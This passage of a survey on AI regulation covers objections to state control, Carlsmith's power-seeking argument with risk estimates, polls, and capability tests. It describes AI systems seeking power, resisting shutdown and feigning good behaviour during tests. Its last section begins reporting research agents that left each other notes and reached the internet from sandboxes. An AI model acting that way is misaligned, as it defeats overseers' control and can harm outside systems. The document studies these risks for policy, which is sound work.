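Without state control, a few company heads whom nobody elected would still hold a great deal of power. Some government powers are also much easier to abuse than others. Winter and Bullock observe that an agency that becomes very good at testing models gains little ability to threaten citizens. They also suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that fail to refuse illegal orders in tests. The objection is most convincing against public ownership and against letting officials halt models at their discretion. Published criteria and quick appeals to a court would make the power to halt models less dangerous, but would somewhat slow the response to an emergency.

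### Handing the lead to less careful countries

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) gives a careful version of the argument from foreign competition. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under-secretary at the US Department of Energy, accepts rules on how people use AI in lending, policing or medical diagnosis, but objects to controlling the development of more capable systems. The three obstacles he describes would not go away with time, although people sometimes present such objections as a warning against regulating too early.

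The first argument is that limits on AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, and companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences. Koonin sees no equivalent for AI, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model's weights in seconds. The second is that countries would have even more reason to cheat on AI limits than on their greenhouse gas promises, which they have repeatedly missed, because AI offers them military power as well as money. Democracies would comply under public scrutiny, but closed states could choose not to. The third is that AI benefits so many fields that oncologists, farmers and teachers would all press their governments to drop the limits.

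Koonin concludes that rules that slow only Western developers would let countries with less accountability take the lead. He would instead require American developers to keep detailed records of tests and incidents for a government body to see. He would also strengthen defences, fund research into how models work internally, and seek narrow treaties on matters such as AI attacks on nuclear command systems.

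The verification argument goes too far. Koonin writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build capable AI, but training a leading system still takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are far easier to detect than a laptop. The argument is stronger for copying existing abilities than for creating new ones. Others who fear the same rivalry draw the opposite conclusion. Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in a companion paper, calls for a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

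The argument from rivalry is even weaker in healthcare. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that accidents caused by careless adoption mostly happen in the country that adopts the technology. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race in nuclear power, where a badly run plant endangered the people living near it. A country that approved unsafe insulin software would mainly injure its own patients, and it is hard to see what strategic advantage it would gain.

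### Free speech and free inquiry

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how far it would protect AI work. They favour restricting dangerous AI, so they have no motive to exaggerate the obstacles. Their predictions differ for each part of the work:

| Part of AI work | Likely to count as protected speech? | Reason |
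|---|---|---|
| Code for training and running models | Yes | People write it, read it and use it to explain ideas to one another |
| Model weights | No | They are instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses them number by number |
| Text a model produces | Yes, as the speech of the person using it | Users express themselves through the model, and listeners have rights too |
| Research findings | Yes, perhaps less so in companies | Courts have long protected academic freedom |

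The first two answers rely largely on a 1990s case in which a researcher, Bernstein, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts sided with him because he used the code to communicate with other researchers. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that a computer runs. Model weights resemble object code in that a computer runs them.

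The government can regulate even protected speech by some methods. To classify AI research as secret and block its publication, however, it would have to show that publishing would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers from AI would meet this standard.

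Licensing the release of models has a better chance in court. Courts allow licences for expression if the rules set clear standards, produce prompt decisions, permit appeals to a court and make the government justify any refusal. The last condition is a problem for proposals that would make developers prove their models safe, because it puts the burden of proof on the government. Courts may waive these conditions if a rule applies regardless of what the speech is about. A test of whether a model tries to seize control of computers might qualify. A ban on instructions for biological weapons concerns content, so the government would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher think it could do so, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was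 imminent.

The law was unsettled at the time because the Supreme Court had never decided whether software, or a language model's output, is speech. Lower courts had often upheld restrictions on code because of what the code does, without agreeing on whether it is speech. Language models make it harder to separate what code says from what it does, since a person can read the same output that another program executes as a command.

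Another objection is moral and doesn't depend on American law. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they include the more catastrophic forecasts about AI among those beliefs. This standard is very hard to meet, because reasonable people disagree about almost every new danger until it has hurt someone. Scientists themselves have sometimes thought secrecy justified. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others began to withhold papers on nuclear fission, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. But the physicists chose secrecy themselves, without any official having to decide which papers were too dangerous to print.

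### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI and offer an alternative. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new technology. If they are right, most harm would arise where people use AI, and the people there would have time to prepare.

They also think a model is often the wrong place to put a safeguard. A criminal and a marketing department may send the same request for a persuasive email, and no one can tell from the wording which of them sent it. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Similarly, a company that screens DNA orders can catch a dangerous one whether the customer learned the sequence from a chatbot or a textbook.

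They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Its opposite is nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. As training gets cheaper, nonproliferation needs ever harsher enforcement, and a single leak would leave a society that relied on it badly exposed. Resilience still involves government, and the measures they list include transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that their argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

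The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable for AI adoption. The group, which expects very rapid progress, says that they look at cautious institutions when individuals adopt AI without asking permission. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that medicine has good reason to move slowly, citing a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One study may not represent all doctors, but it shows that AI can enter medicine without a hospital committee's approval.

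A deeper disagreement is about AI that helps build better AI. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce systems far more capable than people within 2 to 10 years. Ordinary defences would then fail, much as a good password stops common thieves but not a determined intelligence agency. The group also rejects the idea that governments should give little weight to "speculative" risks, meaning those whose true probability may be zero, because uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. In early March 2020, for example, some commentators thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to act on because the forecast relied on unproven assumptions.

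Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded, in their 2026 essay, that briefly restricting a powerful model may help defenders, who could use it to repair weak systems before attackers get it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a sudden break, such as AI improving itself. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI transformative, though they still expected human organisations to limit the pace of change. Their argument therefore depends mainly on whether AI starts to improve itself. Winter and Bullock report that engineers at some leading developers already say AI writes a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems.

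Resilience also has a practical weakness. Schools, hospitals and power companies would have to do much of the work, although developers create the risk and earn the profits. Governments would need to fund this work, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has so far done little. The defences would still help under almost any forecast, but a government that has not built them cannot cite them as a reason to leave developers alone.

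### Narrower forms of control

Regulating uses is the most familiar alternative, and it suits medicine, where regulators already know the setting and can measure harm to patients. It works less well when lawmakers try to cover every use in one law. Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, healthcare and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally prefer rules on uses, warn against labelling a whole field high-risk. An insurer might use one program to read scanned forms and another to reject claims, and the second deserves more scrutiny than the first.

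Rules on how AI is used also come too late for faults that arise in training. It makes little sense to ask customers to detect that a model might deceive them. This is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, so nobody would need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The rules could also cover theft of research secrets or sabotage by staff, which a test of the model would not reveal.

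A developer might split into smaller companies to stay below the limit, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one. A more serious problem is that if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop, a company spending $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the law would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Their proposal also settles only whom to regulate. It leaves open what the duties would be, which could range from publishing a safety policy to constant inspection like that of a nuclear plant.

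Winter and Bullock are more concerned with timing. They see a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, but think nobody yet knows which rules it would need. They warn against guessing, citing a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They therefore argue that governments should hold off on heavy rules and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate, by hiring experts, testing models, collecting confidential reports, protecting whistleblowers and helping companies guard their model weights against theft. Legislators could also pass rules that take effect only when a stated danger appears.

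This plan is attractive for a government that can act quickly on evidence, but the US Congress usually can't. By Winter and Bullock's count, only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. A well-informed agency without legal authority could see a danger coming and be unable to act. The rules with triggers are therefore the most important part of the plan, and legislators would have to agree on them before the danger was obvious.

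## Existential risk: the argument, expert estimates and public opinion

The case for the strictest controls on AI, such as a ban on training more capable models, depends largely on whether AI could end humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument that it could into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can see where they disagree. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks, and he admits that most people he discusses the subject with already share his concern.

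### The six premises

The argument for existential risk concerns AI systems that make plans to reach a goal. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and a system cannot pursue its goal once people have switched it off. A capable planner therefore has a reason to gain power and resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it that aim. If its goal differs from what its developers intended, which researchers call misalignment, it may work against the people trying to correct it. Carlsmith contrasts this with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

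The argument makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. Companies will be able to build, at a bearable cost, systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), that make plans, and that understand how power would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Making systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than making ones that do but still look good enough to use.
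4. Some systems in use will seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 and got about 5%. He also tried low and high values for every premise, which gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

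In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to judge the same premises. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The last column below shows what his 5% estimate would become if he used their number for one premise and kept his own for the rest.

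| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Result with only this premise changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

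Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the chance of a disaster that causes trillion-dollar damage. Multiplying their estimates for the first four premises gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and about 10% for the superforecasters. They disagree mostly about whether such a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control.

### Objections to each premise

The main doubt about the first premise, that AI might not advance far enough by 2070, has weakened a great deal since 2021, as the hacking abilities of Mythos suggest. The second premise would fail if companies could get the same work done with collections of narrow tools, none of which plans or understands power. Companies have since chosen to build AI agents anyway. Treating both premises as certain and keeping the other four numbers gives an estimate of 9.9%.

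The third premise is harder to judge. Carlsmith thought training systems strongly against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. A system could hide its aims during tests, but only if it cared about what happened after release and nobody caught it. Models have already misbehaved in some tests, though on a far smaller scale than the argument requires.

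One objection to the fourth premise is that smaller failures would probably come first, giving governments and companies strong reasons to respond. This objection holds only if they do respond, so it is partly an argument for state control. It also fails if AI systems feign good behaviour until they are powerful enough to stop.

The objection to the fifth premise is the strongest. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate puts the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion. Humanity survived both disasters. A system that outperforms any individual scientist would still face whole governments, armies and companies, which might have trustworthy AI of their own. It would also need factories, laboratories and computers, which are hard to hide. But a world that had already failed to prevent such a disaster might also fail to stop the next one, and people would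 have less time to correct mistakes if AI were speeding up its own development.

The sixth premise raises a question of values, because an AI-controlled future might contain happy or conscious machines and so might not be worthless. Carlsmith replies that if people ever share power with machines, it should be by choice. The superforecasters' 40% may reflect a different view of what counts as a catastrophe more than a different forecast, and he sees little reason to defer to them on that.

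### Objections to multiplying

Multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a small number. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise gets an overall probability of 53% with six premises but 35% with ten, so the result can depend on how many premises an author splits the argument into. People may also rate later premises too low because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones are true. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, efforts to control it have gone badly wrong, and the chance of a total loss of control should be much higher than it looks today.

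The superforecasters' own answers show the difficulty. Their six numbers multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, five times as high.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that the argument lists what must go wrong, but one could equally list what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That list would raise the risk estimate. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a company might release a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and points out that his estimate also leaves out people using AI to seize power.

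He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he already knew his first answer. He also argues that some events do need many things to happen, and that a single overall guess can hide them. The six premises in the original version are useful for finding where people disagree, but the final probability is only as reliable as the six guesses multiplied to produce it.

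### What researchers and forecasters estimate

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those it contacted. One question was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ...", with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

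*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, on the survey's other questions about bad outcomes, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to consequences as serious as extinction. The lower figure matches the one *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites for a question about an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most of the invited researchers did not reply, and it is hard to know whether the worried or the unworried were more likely to answer. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting how governments will react to it.

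The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and they were paid for persuading others as well as for their forecasts. The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, which excludes outcomes where humanity survives but loses power to AI. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, and three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

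Few people changed their minds during the tournament. One participant commented below Carlsmith's post that their group hardly argued. But more argument may not have changed many minds. The institute later brought together 22 people from the two camps. The worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Many of their differences came from broader views, such as how quickly societies change and how well they recover from shocks, which events over a few months are unlikely to settle.

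Both groups may also be unrepresentative, because researchers who think AI will change the world are more likely to join the field, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This self-selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was about 50% before the speakers began.

The newest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey of its standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

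| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters are now slightly more pessimistic than experts about a disaster of this smaller size, but this doesn't show that the gap over extinction has narrowed. Forecasters can agree that AI will probably cause a disaster of that size and still disagree about whether it could kill everyone.

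Some people at the leading companies give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These researchers may have seen unreleased models, but they answered different questions, and journalists are more likely to quote alarming numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models using the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, so their 10% estimate is hardly independent evidence.

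### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They identify three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones and the physics of explosions, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements of this risk differ by a factor of 100 or more.

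A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that his estimates of very rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one of whom always knows the true probability. The other gives the same forecasts except that he never goes below 1%, so he puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate extinction risk ten-thousandfold without it showing in his record.

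They conclude that governments should not base restrictions on AI development on such numbers, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom.

A reader replied under the essay that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Carlsmith had made a similar point, that people's actions express bets about the future even when they make no forecast. Suppose a measure would cost $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1,000 trillion if it worked. A government that rejects it as too expensive is implicitly assuming that it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that loss. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a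 product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that written probabilities at least let others hold people to account for them.

This reply is right that no government can avoid the question, but it doesn't make 5% a better estimate than 0.5%. Officials should not treat a survey median as a measured accident rate.

Some members of the 2026 panel gave low estimates partly because they expected early disasters to make governments regulate AI before 10% of the population died. Citing those estimates as a reason not to regulate would be circular. An official considering a rule needs estimates of the risk with and without it, which the main surveys do not provide.

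### How large a risk would justify intervention?

The level of risk that would justify state control depends on the type of control, because a reporting rule imposes a far smaller burden than a ban. Officials also have to weigh the burden of a control against how much it would reduce the risk, not against the whole risk.

American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. For 340 million Americans that comes to $3,400 trillion, without counting foreigners or future generations. On that basis, a disclosure rule that cost $100 million would be worth having if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 34 million. A halt to frontier development that cost the United States 5% of its economic output, or about $1.5 trillion a year, would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 2,300 for every year it lasted. Even a sceptic who puts the total risk at 0.1% might accept the disclosure rule.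 The halt would be justified only if the risk were much larger and there were good reason to think that other countries would not continue their own development.

The weakness of this arithmetic is that it would justify almost any cheap rule. A rule could just as easily raise the risk by 1 in 34 million, for example by driving away a careful developer, and nobody could tell. Such small changes in probability are therefore a poor basis for a decision, even when the possible loss is very large.

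In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same value of life to public spending. He reasons that if preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of output a year. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

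How much to spend on reducing the risk depends on whether the spending works. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1% of output is justified even if future generations are given no weight. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's blog, reports how the best level changes with the assumptions. In Jones's main case, spending would halve the risk, and the best level is about four times US defence spending. If the original risk is half as large, the best level falls to 8.3% of output. It is 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if future generations count. But nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, so Jones has to assume a figure. The model also supports government funding for safety research, which does not by itself justify licences.

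Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reach a similar conclusion in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. But they warn that a policy based on the value of all future people would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that democratic governments cannot adopt it.

### When growth is worth the danger

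Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, examines how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth 6 times a year's consumption. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains.

One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything. The two balance when a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, because 1% of 10 years' consumption is 10% of one year's. Society should stop at that point. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to buying more things, so society eventually reaches that point.

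How long society should keep developing AI depends on how quickly the happiness people gain from extra wealth declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, society should continue for 40 years, during which consumption rises about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%. If happiness instead levels off at a fixed ceiling, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the accumulated risk is 4.4%. Both cases assume the same growth rate and annual extinction risk, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how wealth affects happiness.

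The model also assumes no economic growth without AI. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* drops that assumption and finds a weaker case for accepting high risk, since people still get richer while they wait. It also considers pausing AI to work on safety, which is closer than a permanent stop to what most supporters of control propose.

Medical gains can justify accepting more risk from AI, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra possessions. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about their own expected years would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death if AI could give them another 40 years. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI extends life. This is a serious argument against slowing AI down, but it applies only to medical gains that require the dangerous kind of AI. An insulin app or a program that reads scans could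 save lives without a more capable frontier model, and a government could speed up work on such tools while restraining frontier models.

### Public opinion

Americans are more worried than most forecasters. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. People can be concerned about a risk without thinking it likely. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of the smaller AI disaster by 2050 at 35%, well below the experts' 62%.

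Most people want the government to act. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

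In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. The poll interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

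These questions make control sound easy. Few people would say they wanted AI out of human control, and "independent safety standards" could mean anything from a yearly report to a licence. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as a drawback, but not delayed cancer treatments or China taking the lead in AI. More people might object to a particular law once they knew what they would lose.

Polls can help show whether a policy is legitimate, but even a perfectly worded poll could not show that it works. Respondents know what they fear and what they would give up to avoid it, but they have no special knowledge of whether a licensing office would spot a dangerous model. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments imposing burdensome limits because of a disputed danger, and that objection is somewhat weaker if most of the public accepts the burden. But people may accept limits without trusting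 those who would impose them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they could trust neither party to do a good job on AI.

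## What tests and incidents show about dangerous AI

Estimates of extinction risk depend on guesses about what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. Tests on current models replace some of those guesses with measurements. Evidence also came from incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at two leading developers got into other companies' computers.

### From an imagined threat to a score

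A capability evaluation starts with an imagined threat, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers. Testers cannot stage the whole crime, so they pick a step the criminal would need and turn it into a task that a model clearly passes or fails. They run the model on many such tasks, count the passes, and use the score to judge the threat.

ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control. It does not test whether the model can find the flaw, which an attacker must do first. It contains 898 real flaws from the Linux kernel, a browser's JavaScript engine and other programs. The model receives a description of a flaw, must use the flaw to run its own code, and proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*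 (2026), a review by an independent research group, the designers think only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way, so a score of 65% would be close to the highest achievable score.

That score doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a hospital. ExploitGym gives the model the flaw and switches off standard security protections, so a high score shows only that the model can turn a known flaw into an attack on a poorly protected machine. Britain's AI Security Institute runs more realistic tests, in which a model must work its way through a simulated network. But a commenter in dgavey's forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* quotes the institute's paper to point out that nobody defends the network and that a model loses no marks for setting off alarms. A model may also have read about old flaws in training, so for GPT-6 Astra, launched in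 September 2026, OpenAI added a test built from flaws of the previous three months.

All of these are capability tests, which measure what a model can do when someone asks it to try its hardest. Developers often remove safeguards for these tests, since a refusal would hide the ability. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example whether it cheats on an impossible task. Propensity depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

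A single success proves that a model has an ability, and a single bad act proves that it has a tendency to act badly. A failure does not rule out the ability, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, and a clean record does not rule out the tendency.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic (2026). CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction.

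Outside checks matter because a developer gains publicity from calling its model dangerous. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

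The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is much weaker. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given the programme up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious, which would still save defenders a lot of work.

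The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that there was no jump and that the model fits the earlier trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, though he too finds its hacking abilities frightening. The disagreement matters for forecasting but not much for security, since a hospital faces the same attack whether or not the ability fits the trend.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up from previous frontier models. Quinn reports that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

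Other models soon caught up. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in a browser engine with the standard protections on, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%. OpenAI judged that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, which means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards five months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

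### Whether AI helps novices make a virus

The usual fear about AI in biology is that a model could give a beginner the skills of a trained virologist. Models outscore experts on several written tests of biological knowledge, but much laboratory work depends on hands-on practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each of them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a kind of virus found in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a group that could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of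 their safety filters off, or to a group that had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), although chance could explain the gap. More of them also got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

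This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because only nine people finished the core tasks. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate on those tasks to a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it more than two and a half times. The participants also worked alone and had eight weeks, whereas a terrorist group could pool its skills and take longer. The models are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

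*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied novices at a desk instead. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each. Such studies are cheaper to repeat with each new model, but they can only show whether AI improves a beginner's answers. The participants in Hong and colleagues' study had access to good answers and still mostly failed.

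Nobody has published a laboratory trial of this size with late-2026 models. OpenAI rates its November models "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical", so it treats the danger as real enough to need strong safeguards. Experts are a separate worry because they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

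### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, inside isolated virtual machines called sandboxes. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they began leaving one another notes in a piece of shared company software, and some reached the internet.

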